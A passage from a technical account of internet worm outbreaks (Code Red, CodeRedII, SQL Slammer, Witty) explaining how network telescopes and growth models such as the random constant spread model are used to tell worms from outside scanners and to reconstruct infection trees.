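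The worm also interfered with the recording. At 16:30 UTC a router filter meant to relieve congestion on the UCSD campus cut off the telescope, and the researchers had to use a sample of the traffic taken at the router instead. That sample had a gap, and when it resumed, every machine infected between 16:51 and 17:21 seemed to appear in the same minute, which produced a spike of 7,700 new infections. Someone who didn't know about the gap might think the spike showed an attacker starting to attack a prepared list of machines.

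One machine can also appear under several addresses, because many internet providers give customers addresses that change. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore and colleagues recorded about two million addresses sending out the worm, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. In many small networks, the total number of addresses seen over the two weeks was up to fifteen times the largest number active at once. The researchers concluded that counting addresses over more than 24 hours does not measure the size of an outbreak.

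Even a one-day count of scanning addresses can overstate the number of infected machines. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) runs a network telescope of about 284,000 addresses. In late spring 2025, its records seemed to show a sudden outbreak in Japan, with up to 12,700 machines scanning in a day. NICT then connected back to addresses that had been active in the previous ten minutes and confirmed only about 600 new video recorders of the make it suspected. It concluded that changing addresses had probably inflated the count.

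Telescopes can also undercount infections, because computers in most homes and offices share one public address, and several infected machines behind it appear as a single source. The Code Red researchers tried to spot such cases by looking for addresses that sent unusually many probes, but infected machines varied so much in speed that only the most extreme cases stood out. Their data also included 390 addresses of a kind used only inside private networks, which they took as a sign that the worm had infected many more machines they couldn't observe.

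### CodeRedII, a different worm through the same flaw

On 4 August 2001 another worm began to attack the same flaw. It was named after the text "CodeRedII" in its code, but it was a separate program. A restart removed Code Red but not the new worm, so owners of infected servers needed to know which worm they had.

The telescope data did not show that a new worm, CodeRedII, had arrived. Both worms sent connection requests to port 80, CodeRedII mostly infected machines that Code Red had infected before, and neither the number of probing machines nor the number of probes rose noticeably. The researchers could not tell the two worms apart without the payload, which a passive telescope never receives because it does not answer connection requests. A web server answers them, and the request it then receives contains a copy of the worm. Anyone who saves that copy can compare the two programs or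 search it for the worm's name.

The security company Arbor Networks found about three CodeRedII probes for each Code Red probe. Moore and colleagues warned that this did not necessarily mean three times as many infected machines, because the ratio depended heavily on where it was measured. In November, Song (2001) announced Arbor's report in *A Snapshot of Global Internet Worm Activity* and pronounced CodeRedII dead, while the original Code Red was still very active. This fits CodeRedII's design, as it was written to shut itself down on 1 October.

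CodeRedII mostly probed addresses close to the infected machine's own. Half of its probes went to addresses in the same /8, three eighths to the same /16, and only one eighth to completely random addresses. Neighbouring computers often run the same software and sit behind the same defences, so this made a probe more likely to find another vulnerable server.

Because of this preference, a probe from a distant CodeRedII machine reaches a given /8 with a chance of only 1/8 × 1/256, or 1/2,048. A /8 telescope therefore receives the same share of these probes as a /11 telescope would receive from a worm that scans uniformly. Moore and colleagues write in *Network Telescopes* that a bias in choosing addresses makes a telescope behave as if it had a different size, and that investigators can seldom correct for this without the worm's code.

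The effect is reversed for a telescope with infected neighbours. Suppose a /16 telescope sits in a populated /8. A CodeRedII machine elsewhere in that /8 sends about one probe in 512 to the telescope, while a machine outside the /8 sends one in 524,288. Because the telescope receives about a thousand times as many probes from the nearby machine, an investigator could easily conclude that the outbreak was concentrated in that part of the internet. Such differences are not rare. Observers had found huge discrepancies in how much of the same threat different monitoring points recorded, and Cooke, Mao and Jahanian (2006) traced the causes in *Hotspots*.

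CodeRedII also waited a day after infecting a machine before restarting it and beginning to scan. An infection time taken from telescope data would therefore be a day late. An administrator who checked the machine's logs for the hours before it started scanning would find no attack, and might wrongly conclude that the program had been there all along or had got in some other way.

### What telescopes record now

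In 2001, investigators could easily tell the 359,000 machines infected with Code Red from a few hundred background scanners. There is far more background scanning now. Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues found in *Have you SYN me?* (2024) that scanning had increased thirtyfold in ten years, and that well-known scanning institutions now probe every IPv4 address on every port.

NICT recorded 701 billion packets in 2025, or about 2.5 million for each address it watches, nearly five times as many as in 2016. It classified 55.0% of them as apparent research or survey scans, down from 60.2% in 2024. It traced 34.4% of the packets to 87 organisations it could name. Palo Alto Networks sent the most, about 51.6 billion, followed by Censys with 49.3 billion. Both are American companies that sell information about which computers and services are exposed on the internet.

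NICT attributed another 20.6% to survey scanners that it could not name. It identifies these as addresses that send at least 300,000 packets to at least 30 different ports in a single day, and sets their traffic aside before looking for attacks. This rule would not remove a worm like Code Red, because a Code Red machine scanning at 11 probes a second would send NICT's telescope about 63 packets a day, all to one port. But the rule would also miss a survey scanner that works slowly or checks only a few ports, and NICT would count it among the attackers.

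Investigators can still use a scanning signature to pick out infected machines in all this traffic. NICT estimates how many devices carry Mirai, a program that infects household equipment, by looking for a peculiarity in the packets Mirai sends.

But there are now fewer telescopes, and some have shrunk, because unused IPv4 addresses have become valuable and their owners sell them or put them to use. *Merit Network Telescope* (Ismail, Hammad and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the longest-running American telescopes, which had a /8 until 2018 and has about 475,000 addresses today. A machine scanning like Code Red would now take an average of fourteen minutes to reach it, instead of 23 seconds. The telescope's archive is also missing 28,549 hourly files between October 2005 and June 2025, about one hour in six, and more than half of these are from 2011 to 2014. A scan that seems to begin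 just after a gap may have begun earlier.

The UCSD telescope is down to 63.56% of its original size. That would still be enough to detect a worm that scans at random, but much of today's scanning is not random. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) compared the UCSD telescope over two weeks in April 2025 with a little-known /16 telescope in the Netherlands and with 336 addresses rented from five cloud companies. The rented machines were set up to record traffic and never respond. Together, the three telescopes detected 941,000 scanning addresses, and only 0.60% of these appeared in all three.

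Size explains some of this gap. A machine scanning at random at Code Red's speed would take about thirteen days on average to reach any of the 336 cloud addresses, so the cloud telescope had little chance of noticing slow random scanners. But size can't explain why only the cloud telescope detected 6,850 addresses as scanners, because the UCSD telescope is tens of thousands of times as large. These scanners seem to choose cloud companies' addresses deliberately. They concentrated on ports for encrypted web pages and mail, while the most common target at the other two telescopes was port 23, used by telnet. Kempen and colleagues also note that the classical telescopes' address ranges are well known, so scanners can easily avoid them. The UCSD telescope might therefore detect little of a worm that attacked only machines in the cloud.

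Telescopes are poorly suited to IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, because its addresses are 128 bits long and no machine could find targets by guessing at random among 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Scanners have to rely on hints, such as which address blocks networks announce to each other. In *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners* (2025), two telescopes whose blocks had their own announcements received between ten thousand and a million times as much traffic as two covered by the announcement of a larger block. The traffic at an IPv6 telescope therefore depends on how its operators announce it, and the formula for random scanning no longer applies. Security companies are prominent among IPv6 scanners too. In *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025), a study of scans of a content delivery network, a single American cybersecurity company sent 14.1% of the packets.

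A sudden rise in probes is weaker evidence of a worm than it was in 2001, because security companies and attackers both start looking for vulnerable machines when someone announces a new flaw, and an attacker can now scan all of IPv4 within one or two days. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (Ismail, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 million packets that reached the Merit telescope over ten days in January 2025 and found that 392 addresses had sent 81% of them. A worm's traffic would come from many more addresses, since every infected machine scans at roughly the same modest rate.

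Late on 19 January, traffic from Google's cloud, Microsoft's cloud and a hosting company called Skynet Network surged at the same time. This may have been a coordinated campaign, as Ismail and colleagues interpret it, but anyone can rent cloud machines, and unconnected customers may start scanning on the same day because they read the same news. The records contain no payloads that could show whether the scans were coordinated.

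They do mark probes that bear the signatures of ZMap and Masscan, two scanning programs that anyone can download. Identifying the Code Red program was enough to show that the probes came from a worm, because the program spread by itself. A ZMap signature only shows which tool someone used, and two machines with the same signature may have nothing else in common.

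## Infection timelines: what the growth curves of Code Red and SQL Slammer show

An infection timeline records when investigators first saw each machine infected. Timelines can help distinguish a worm from an outside attacker because only a worm's victims join in the attack, so the number of victims grows differently in the two cases.

### The random constant spread model

Stuart Staniford, president of the security company Silicon Defense, worked out the basic mathematics on the night after the Code Red outbreak of 19 July 2001. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, published it as the random constant spread model. It has five symbols:

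- *N* is the number of vulnerable machines that an attacker can reach from the internet.
- *a* is the proportion of those machines that the worm has infected so far.
- *t* is the time in hours.
- *K* is the initial compromise rate, the number of machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost all the others are still clean.
- *T* is a constant that fixes when the outbreak happens.

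The model assumes that infected machines pick their targets completely at random and that *K* is the same for all of them. It also assumes that infecting a machine twice has no effect, and that nobody patches, cleans or switches off a machine during the outbreak.

At time *t* there are *Na* infected machines. Each would infect *K* others an hour if all the rest were clean, but only a share 1 − *a* of the vulnerable machines it hits are clean, so it infects *K*(1 − *a*). In a short time d*t*, the number of new infections is therefore

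*N* d*a* = (*Na*) *K*(1 − *a*) d*t*

Dividing both sides by *N* d*t* gives

d*a*/d*t* = *Ka*(1 − *a*)

To solve this, put everything that contains *a* on one side and integrate, which gives ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] = *K*(*t* − *T*), and so

*a* = e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)))

This is the logistic equation, which epidemiologists had long used for diseases in which everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else. Well before *T*, the proportion infected grows exponentially. At *T* it is one half, and afterwards it levels off towards 1.

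*N* cancels out of the equation, so a worm with a given *K* takes as long to infect half of a large population as half of a small one. But *K* depends on *N*, because a machine that sends *r* random probes an hour hits on average *rN*/2³² vulnerable machines. *K* therefore rises if the worm scans faster or more machines have the flaw.

### A worm and a scanner compared

Suppose 360,000 machines are vulnerable, ten of them carry a worm, and *K* is 1.8 an hour, the value Staniford found for Code Red. Early on, the number of infected machines grows by a factor of e^1.8, or about six, every hour.

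Now suppose an outsider attacks the same 360,000 machines by sending about 150,000 probes a second, enough to probe every IPv4 address in eight hours. If the outsider never tries the same address twice, the scan finds 45,000 victims an hour. If the outsider picks addresses at random, more and more probes land on addresses already tried, so the number of new victims each hour falls.

| Hour | New victims of the worm | Scanner that never repeats an address | Scanner that picks addresses at random |
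|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45,000 | 42,300 |
| 2 | 305 | 45,000 | 37,300 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 45,000 | 32,900 |
| 4 | 10,700 | 45,000 | 29,100 |
| 5 | 53,200 | 45,000 | 25,700 |
| 6 | 141,400 | 45,000 | 22,600 |
| 7 | 113,500 | 45,000 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 31,900 | 45,000 | 17,600 |

The early hours distinguish the worm from the random scanner, because someone who began counting in hour 6 would see falling numbers from both. Those hours are also the hardest to observe. A /16 telescope receives a probe from each Code Red machine about once every 99 minutes, so in the first two hours it would receive only about 120 probes from the worm, which could easily be lost among those of ordinary scanners.

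### How the second version of Code Red came to light

Administrators suspected a new version of Code Red before anyone had fitted a growth curve. On 19 July, Kelly Martin of the American Farm Bureau Federation told a security mailing list that the organisation's main web server had taken more than 500 hits since about 10 am, after none in logs going back to 10 July. Martin suspected "a fresh launch, possibly with a modified code base". Ken Eichman, a security engineer at the Chemical Abstracts Service in Ohio, saw the same jump. *'Code Red' does not seem to be scanning for IIS* (Eichman, 2001) reports probes from 8,247 addresses on 18 July and from 115,124 in a single hour on 19 July.

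Staniford posted his model at 12:48 am Pacific time on 20 July and described it as "late night, hasty math". In *Code-Red: An analytic model of its spread* (2001) he tested two theories on Eichman's hourly counts. One was the random spread described above. The other was based on the first version's fixed seeds. If every copy works through the same lists at the same speed, all the infected machines together find only about *K* new victims an hour, as many as one machine would find alone, and the total rises in a straight line.

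Staniford thought the second theory was "obviously hopeless" as an explanation of the counts. The table below compares the counts with the random spread model, using the values Staniford and colleagues published: *K* = 1.8, *T* = 11.9 and a peak of 510,000 scans an hour. The third column subtracts about 13,300 scans an hour, the average for the nine hours before the rise.

| Hour beginning (US Eastern) | Scans recorded | Scans above the earlier level | Model |
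|---|---|---|---|
| 9 am | 16,819 | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| 10 am | 36,589 | 23,300 | 16,200 |
| 11 am | 116,083 | 102,800 | 84,300 |
| Noon | 295,348 | 282,100 | 277,900 |
| 1 pm | 466,542 | 453,300 | 448,100 |
| 2 pm | 520,973 | 507,700 | 498,600 |

Between 9 and 10 am the number of excess scans grew by a factor of 6.6, close to the model's factor of six. Staniford and colleagues fitted the number of scans because a telescope receives a fixed share of all probes as soon as machines send them, while the number of scanning addresses a small telescope has seen lags behind the outbreak.

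Running the model backwards gives almost no infected machines in the early hours of 19 July. Staniford concluded that someone must have released this worm that morning, so it could not be the one that had been circulating for a week. About eleven hours after his post, eEye announced that it had found and disassembled a second version, and it named his analysis as the reason for its search. According to Maiffret (2001), in *CodeRed*, the two versions differed by about thirteen bytes. The new one used the time of day in choosing its targets and no longer defaced web pages. In a reply the same day, Staniford (2001) reported that data from three sites agreed on about 1.8 infections an hour.

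Eichman (2001), in *Code Red worm address generator pattern*, also counted how many different addresses in his /16 received probes each hour. Until 8 am the number was about 500 or 600, as one would expect if the infected machines all used the same lists. By 2 pm it was 60,881 out of 65,536. More machines following the old lists would have hit the same few hundred addresses more often, so this count is arguably better evidence than the curve that the program had changed.

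The fit alone would not have shown that Code Red was a worm, because a logistic curve has three adjustable parameters (*K*, *T* and the height of the peak), enough to match many rises that level off. Staniford assumed it was a worm, since eEye had already disassembled the first version, and used the curve to choose between two kinds of worm.

Calculating *K* without the curve gives a partial check. Code Red's 11 probes a second come to 39,600 an hour, which with 359,104 vulnerable machines gives a *K* of 3.3. That is about twice the fitted value, but the inputs are rough. Infected machines probed at widely varying speeds, and the machine count is based on addresses seen over a whole day, so it may include some machines more than once.

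### Why the July curve turned down

In the model, the number of infected machines can level off but never fall. Eichman's counts fell from 513,894 scans in the hour after 4 pm to 449,712 in the hour after 7 pm, the last before the worm's programmed stop. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, attribute this to owners patching, cleaning and disconnecting machines, and to the worm's traffic overloading some routers, which slowed its scanning. The model leaves out both. The UCSD records show that more than 150,000 infected machines had stopped scanning before the worm's stopping time.

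Their equation for the number of machines *I* that are infected and still active is

d*I*/d*t* = *β*(*t*)[*N* − *R* − *I* − *Q*]*I* − d*R*/d*t*

Here *R* is the number of machines that owners have cleaned or cut off after infection, and *Q* is the number they have protected before infection. The infection rate *β*(*t*) falls as the network clogs up. If *R* and *Q* are zero and *β* is constant, the equation reduces to Staniford's, with *K* equal to *βN*.

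The two models give different estimates of how far the worm had spread that afternoon. Staniford and colleagues concluded that it had found most of the vulnerable servers a few hours before it stopped. Zou and colleagues estimate that it had infected only about 60% of them by 3 pm Eastern. Their curve matches the decline better, but it has more adjustable numbers, and they had no separate count of vulnerable servers to test the 60% against. The upper part of a growth curve is therefore a poor guide to how many machines a worm has missed.

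### The fall in *K* and the patching of servers

Code Red began to spread again on 1 August, after machines with wrong clocks had kept it active. That morning Staniford fitted his model to hourly counts up to 6 am from Dave Goldsmith of Intelsat. He estimated *K* at about 0.75 and predicted that the worm would run out of new victims early that afternoon, Pacific time (Staniford's *CodeRed Activity*, 2001). Just after 6 pm, Staniford's *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (2001) reported that it had mostly done so and put *K* at about 0.7. The successful forecast supports the model better than a curve fitted to complete data would, because he chose *K* before he saw the growth slow.

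The worm's code was the same as in July, so each infected machine presumably scanned at the same speed. The fall in *K* from 1.8 to 0.7 should then mean that only 39% as many machines were open to attack. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the systems in the eleven days between the outbreaks.

But the estimate of 0.7 is uncertain. Goldsmith had noted that traffic was growing by about 75% an hour, and Staniford took this as confirmation of a *K* of 0.75. In the model, growth of 75% an hour means that e^*K* is 1.75, so *K* is 0.56. Other counts from the same morning support the lower figure. In Eichman's *13:00 EDT http scan update from cas.org* (2001), scans multiplied by an average of 1.75 an hour between 1 am and 9 am. Bellovin (2001), in *Code Red growth stats*, divided each total on a public tracking site by the one before. The ratios stayed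 mostly between 1.6 and 1.8 and then fell to 1.16. Calculating these ratios is a quick way to see exponential growth begin to fail without fitting a curve.

A *K* of 0.56 would mean that even fewer machines were still vulnerable, about 31% as many as in July. Direct measurements suggested that more were. Moore and colleagues surveyed 10,000 machines a day, drawn at random from those infected in July, and found that only 32% had been patched before the worm returned. On 1 August they counted about 275,000 infected addresses, 77% as many as on 19 July.

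Several things could explain the gap. *K* falls whenever the worm can't reach a machine. Some internet providers blocked web traffic to their customers, and some owners switched their servers off. Many addresses in the survey gave no answer, so it provided little information about those machines. And if Zou and colleagues are right that the July outbreak ended with many vulnerable servers still uninfected, 359,104 is too low a starting point for the comparison. The fall in *K* is good evidence that the worm could reach far fewer machines in August, but much weaker evidence about how many people had installed the patch.

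Chance probably explains little of the difference between the two outbreaks. Rohloff and Basar point out that random scanning can make similar worms spread at different overall rates. But when Zou and colleagues simulated an outbreak 100 times, starting with ten infected machines in a population of a million, the number infected at any time differed between runs by at most 0.227% of the population.

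### SQL Slammer

SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread so fast that its early growth was over before anyone could react. It started just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 and attacked two Microsoft database products, SQL Server and its smaller Desktop Engine. David Litchfield of Next Generation Security Software had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. The main accounts come from a team that included several of the Code Red researchers. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, gave a preliminary analysis, and the team published a revised version in a journal that summer.

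Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into one packet of 404 bytes. It travelled by UDP, a protocol that doesn't require the sender to wait for an answer. Each thread of Code Red had to open a connection and wait for a reply, for up to 21 seconds by Zou and colleagues' account. A machine infected with Slammer sent out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Researchers saw one machine send 26,000 copies a second, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000, some 360 times Code Red's rate.

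Slammer reached its full scanning rate, more than 55 million scans a second, in about three minutes and infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten. It did nothing else to them, but its traffic cut many organisations off from the internet. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. Many networks blocked the worm's port within an hour, which reduced the traffic but came too late to prevent infections.

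Investigators could identify Slammer's probes more easily than Code Red's. Every Slammer packet contained the complete worm, so even a passive telescope recorded its code, and hardly any legitimate traffic used the same port. Counting the infected machines was harder than identifying the probes, partly because of mistakes by the worm's author.

Slammer chose its targets with a number generator that calculated each address from the one before. The worm's author got one of the constants wrong and failed to clear a value left over in memory. As a result, each copy stayed in one of several closed loops of addresses and never covered all of them. Some loops left out entire /16 blocks, so many infected machines could never have probed a given network telescope.

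Each copy's starting point depended on how many milliseconds its computer had been running. These times varied enough that the copies together covered the whole internet evenly, so the researchers could estimate the total scanning rate from a small block of addresses, even though they couldn't list the machines responsible. Their monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first thirty minutes, which is a minimum count.

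Slammer's growth rate suggests a higher number of vulnerable machines. In *Slammer Worm Dissection*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) fitted the random constant spread model to firewall and intrusion-detection logs collected by the DShield project, with a *K* of 6.7 a minute. At 4,000 scans a second, an infected machine could infect 6.7 others a minute only if about 120,000 machines were vulnerable. This figure is rough because the average scanning rate is approximate, but it fits the researchers' view that the true number was well above their count.

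The best record of the first minutes came from the University of Wisconsin, which logged every packet sent to an unused network. The logging stopped temporarily about two minutes and forty seconds after the worm began to spread, shortly before the scanning rate peaked. The other networks recorded only samples of their traffic, which were too coarse to measure such short periods.

The researchers also could not work out which machines were infected first. Their monitors covered about 1/16,384 of all addresses, so a typical copy of the worm that could reach them at all would have taken about four seconds to do so. At the fitted *K*, the number of infected machines grows by more than half in four seconds, so the order in which machines first appeared on the monitors is a poor guide to the order in which they were infected. Nobody found patient zero, the machine where the outbreak started.

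### Doubling times

The preliminary report on Slammer stated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. Both figures appear to be 1/*K* rather than the doubling time. The report gave Slammer's *K* as 7 a minute, and 60/7 is 8.6 seconds. Moore and colleagues had earlier fitted Code Red with a *K* of 1.6 an hour, and 60/1.6 is 37.5 minutes.

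In the model, though, an outbreak grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a time of 1/*K*. Setting e^(*Kt*) equal to 2 gives a doubling time of ln 2/*K*, or about 0.69/*K*, which is about 26 minutes for Code Red and 6 seconds for Slammer. In the journal version the researchers left out the 8.5 seconds but kept the "leisurely" 37 minutes. The mistake lengthens both figures by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect their conclusion that Slammer was about a hundred times faster. It does matter to anyone who calculates *K* from a published doubling time, or compares that time with one measured directly from counts.

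### Worms without the curve, and the curve without a worm

Code Red's first version was a worm, but it did not grow exponentially. For the nine hours before the second version took off, Eichman's network received between 12,699 and 13,746 scans an hour, presumably mostly from the first version. An investigator with data from only those nine hours would have seen a nearly flat line and might reasonably have blamed scanners working at a steady rate. A lack of exponential growth is evidence against a worm only if the worm's copies search independently.

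Other worms break different assumptions of the model. CodeRedII preferred nearby addresses, so its growth depended on how vulnerable machines clustered, and Staniford and colleagues found this much harder to model. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, spread in at least five ways, including through email and infected web pages. At the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, its probes rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour. A worm that starts from a hit list, a set of targets chosen in advance, could also skip the slow beginning. In each case an investigator may see a sudden jump, much like the start of a large outside scan.

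The levelling-off of the curve is no more reliable as evidence than its start. Slammer's scanning rate followed the model closely, then abruptly went flat because the networks had no capacity left, before the worm had run out of machines to infect. An outside attacker whose traffic filled the same networks would produce the same flat top.

Exponential growth can also occur without a worm. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed four flaws in Exchange, its mail server, and attackers rushed to use them. According to *Exploits on Organizations World-wide Doubling Every Two to Three Hours* (2021), by the security company Check Point, attempts on the organisations it monitors doubled every two to three hours over a 24-hour period. The Code Red worm doubled about every 60 to 75 minutes in August 2001, only two or three times faster than the Exchange attacks. *Exploits on Organizations Worldwide Grow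 Tenfold after Microsoft's Revelation of Four Zero-days* (2021), by Balmas, Finkelsteen and colleagues at Check Point, counted 700 attempts on 11 March and more than 7,200 on 15 March, an average doubling time of a little over a day.

Such a curve is unsurprising because people share exploits. If each attacker passes the exploit to others, the number of attackers can grow much as the number of infected machines does in a worm outbreak, even though no victim's machine attacks others.

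Attacks by hand did not always grow exponentially. *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000) examined incidents reported to CERT for three widely used exploits. The total followed *C* = *I* + *S*√*M*, where *M* is the time since the exploit came into use and *I* and *S* are constants fitted to the data. New reports therefore become steadily rarer, and the number added since the start doubles only when the elapsed time quadruples. This is easy to tell from early exponential growth. But the figures count reports, which people file late or not at all, and they predate today's attack tools.

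Speed is weaker evidence of a worm than it used to be. Probing every IPv4 address in an hour takes about 1.2 million probes a second. A machine with a 100-megabit connection could in principle send 30,000 Slammer packets a second, so about forty such machines could cover the internet in an hour without first infecting other machines. A probe that only checks whether a port is open can be as small as 40 bytes, and sending 1.2 million of those a second takes less than 400 megabits a second. One machine with a gigabit connection and a fast scanner such as ZMap can therefore probe every address in under an hour.

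Such a scan would still look different from Slammer. A telescope would receive the scanner's probes from one address, or forty, at a steady rate from the first minute, whereas Slammer's probes came from a growing number of addresses that reached at least 75,000. An attacker with a large botnet could imitate both the number of addresses and its growth by switching on more machines every few seconds, though there is no obvious reason to do so.

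A worm can also spread too slowly for its growth to stand out. Staniford and colleagues warned of "contagion" worms that would not scan and would spread only through connections people were making anyway. They estimated that one could infect more than ten million machines. It would send almost nothing to unused addresses, so a telescope would record no growth curve.

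## Reconstructing who infected whom: the Witty worm

A growth curve shows the number of victims over time, but not which machine attacked each one. An infection tree links each victim to the machine that infected it, back to patient zero. Investigators who can build one have direct evidence of a worm.

Researchers came closest to this with the Witty worm, which began to spread at about 04:45 UTC on 20 March 2004, one day after the flaw it used was publicly announced. It attacked firewalls and other security products made by Internet Security Systems (ISS). These products inspected passing traffic for messages from the chat service ICQ, and a flaw in the inspection let an outsider run code on the machine. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimate that the worm infected at most 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes. It overwrote random parts of each machine's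 disk until the machine crashed.

Like Slammer, Witty fitted into one UDP packet, so the UCSD telescope recorded complete copies of it. The telescope received only one in 256 of the copies sent, but Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) worked out the rest from these in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*.

### From one packet to the random number generator

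Witty chose its targets with a linear congruential generator, which calculates each number from the one before:

*X*ₙ₊₁ = (*aX*ₙ + *b*) mod 2³²

Here *a* and *b* are constants in the worm's code, and "mod 2³²" means keeping only the last 32 bits of the result. With Witty's constants, the sequence passes through every 32-bit number once before it repeats. The formula also works backwards, so anyone who knows one number in the sequence can calculate all the earlier and later ones.

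Each packet used four consecutive numbers. The first 16 bits of the first number and the first 16 bits of the second made up the destination address. The first 16 bits of the third gave the destination port, and the fourth set the packet's length. A recorded packet therefore contained the first 16 bits of three consecutive numbers.

The missing half of the first number had only 65,536 possible values, and Kumar and colleagues tried them all. They attached each candidate to the known half, applied the formula, and checked whether the result began with the 16 bits of the second number visible in the packet. A wrong candidate has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing this test, so about one should survive along with the right one, and the researchers did find about two survivors on average. They then applied the formula again and compared the result with the port, which always left exactly one candidate.

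This was not quite enough to list everything a machine had sent, because Witty sometimes restarted its generator. After every 20,000 packets, it picked one of eight possible disks at random and tried to open it. If the disk existed, the worm overwrote a block and restarted the generator from a new seed, the number of milliseconds since the computer was last switched on. Otherwise, it continued with the same sequence.

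Each attempt to open a disk used up one extra random number, which shifted the pattern of four numbers per packet. The researchers could detect these shifts, and since the attempts came exactly 20,000 packets apart, they could narrow each seed down to hundreds or thousands of candidates. The seeds were clock readings in milliseconds, so if a machine restarted its generator twice, ten minutes apart, the later seed had to be about 600,000 higher. The researchers compared the candidates across many restarts, and only the true seeds had the right differences.

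With the seeds, Kumar and colleagues could reproduce a machine's full list of packets and calculate when it had last booted and how many disks it had. To check the generator states, they estimated each machine's network speed from the UCSD recordings and again from those of a second telescope, run by the University of Wisconsin. The two estimates agreed closely for about 99% of the machines.

### Matching victims with attackers

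To find out which machine had infected a new victim, the researchers noted when the victim first appeared at the telescope. They then searched the packet lists of the machines already infected for a packet sent to the victim's address in the ten seconds before it appeared.

Such a match is rarely a coincidence. At the height of the outbreak the telescope recorded about 11,000 Witty packets a second and lost about 30% of those sent to it because its connection was full. All the infected machines together were therefore sending about 4 million packets a second (11,000 ÷ 0.7 × 256). That is 40 million packets in ten seconds for 4.3 billion addresses, so the chance that an unrelated packet went to a given address in that time is about 1%.

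Kumar and colleagues also compared when all packets were sent to eventual victims with when those victims appeared. The number of packets peaked sharply in the 10 seconds before a victim appeared. If the packets had nothing to do with the infections, their number should change only gradually from one ten-second interval to the next. Outside attackers would not produce this peak, because nothing would make earlier victims contact a machine just before it was infected.

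The method works less well for slow machines. Shannon and Moore found that 61% of infected machines sent between about 11 and 60 packets a second. A machine that sends 11 a second has only about a 35% chance of reaching the telescope within ten seconds, so a search limited to that period would often miss the machine that infected it. Kumar and colleagues reported the peak but left a full tree of who infected whom to later work.

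### Addresses that Witty never tried

Witty's number generator produced every 32-bit number, but the worm's author mistakenly formed each address by joining halves of two different numbers, which left some addresses out. Kumar and colleagues ran through the whole sequence and found that 431,554,560 addresses never came up and equally many came up twice. Both groups were spread fairly evenly over the internet, so the mistake created something close to a controlled experiment.

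| Times the address comes up in the sequence | Share of all addresses | Infected addresses in the first 75 minutes | Share of infected addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10.05% | 404 | 3.2% |
| Once | 79.9% | 10,638 | 85.4% |
| Twice | 10.05% | 1,409 | 11.3% |

If outsiders had picked the victims in some other way, about 10% of the 12,451 infected addresses, or 1,250, should have been ones that Witty never tried, but only 404 were. Machines at addresses that came up twice also caught the worm sooner. Of the machines at these addresses that Witty infected in the first 75 minutes, half were infected within 1,000 seconds, compared with about a third for addresses that came up once. This is what one would expect if infected machines were spreading the worm, since they sent more packets to the addresses that came up twice.

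Some of the 404 exceptions were probably machines that had several addresses or changed address after infection. Others may have caught the worm from packets addressed to other machines. Some ISS products were network sensors, which examine all the traffic on a connection, so any Witty packet that passed one could infect it. Twelve of the 404 appeared in the first ten seconds of the outbreak and were part of a larger puzzle.

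### The military machines

Kumar and colleagues calculated how long each machine had been running and noticed a group that had all restarted 29 days before the outbreak. These belonged to a set of 135 infected machines in one /16 block, which they traced to a single US military site. Of the 135, 110 appeared at the telescope within ten seconds of the worm's first packet. By contrast, 81 infected machines at an educational institution appeared one by one throughout the outbreak, though many of them had also restarted at about the same time as each other.

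Random scanning could not have found the military machines so quickly if each was listening only at its own address. Shannon and Moore report that an infected machine sent 357 packets a second on average. At that rate, one copy of the worm would take about 17 minutes to hit one of 12,000 vulnerable addresses. They put the chance of a single copy infecting 110 machines in ten seconds at less than 1 in 10⁶⁰⁷.

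They thought the attacker might have used a hit list, or might already have controlled these machines and set the worm to start on all of them at once. Kumar and colleagues considered a third explanation, that the machines were sensors overhearing traffic for large blocks of addresses.

They rejected the idea that an attacker already controlled the machines because the machines behaved exactly like other victims, including in how they restarted their generators after damaging a disk. This evidence is fairly weak, since an attacker with control could have started the ordinary worm on them.

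Their argument against overhearing seemed stronger. A sensor that watched its own /16 could catch the worm only from a packet sent to that /16. According to the reconstructed packet lists, no infected machine had sent anything to the block before a significant number of the military machines began scanning. The remaining explanation was the hit list. Kumar and colleagues speculated that an attacker who knew where the military had installed ISS products, and who wrote a worm so soon after the announcement, was an ISS "insider".

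The press reported the claim, for example in eWeek's *Report Says Military Computers Helped Spread Witty Worm* (2005). McLellan's mailing-list post *analysis of the Witty worm* (2005) praised the rest of the paper but called the accusation "gratuitous".

The hit-list explanation turned out to be wrong. Robert Graham, writing for Errata Security (2014), explained that the /16 was assigned to Fort Huachuca in Arizona, whose staff monitored networks for the rest of the Army. The staff gave their sensors addresses from the fort's block but installed them at other bases, where the sensors watched other, much larger blocks. The 2005 check had therefore looked for the infecting packets in the wrong place.

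A sensor watching a /8 is about 16.8 million times as likely to receive a random Witty packet as a machine with one address. Graham estimated that the Defense Department owned about 20% of all IPv4 addresses and that the sensors watched perhaps half of them. If so, about one in ten random packets would have reached a sensor.

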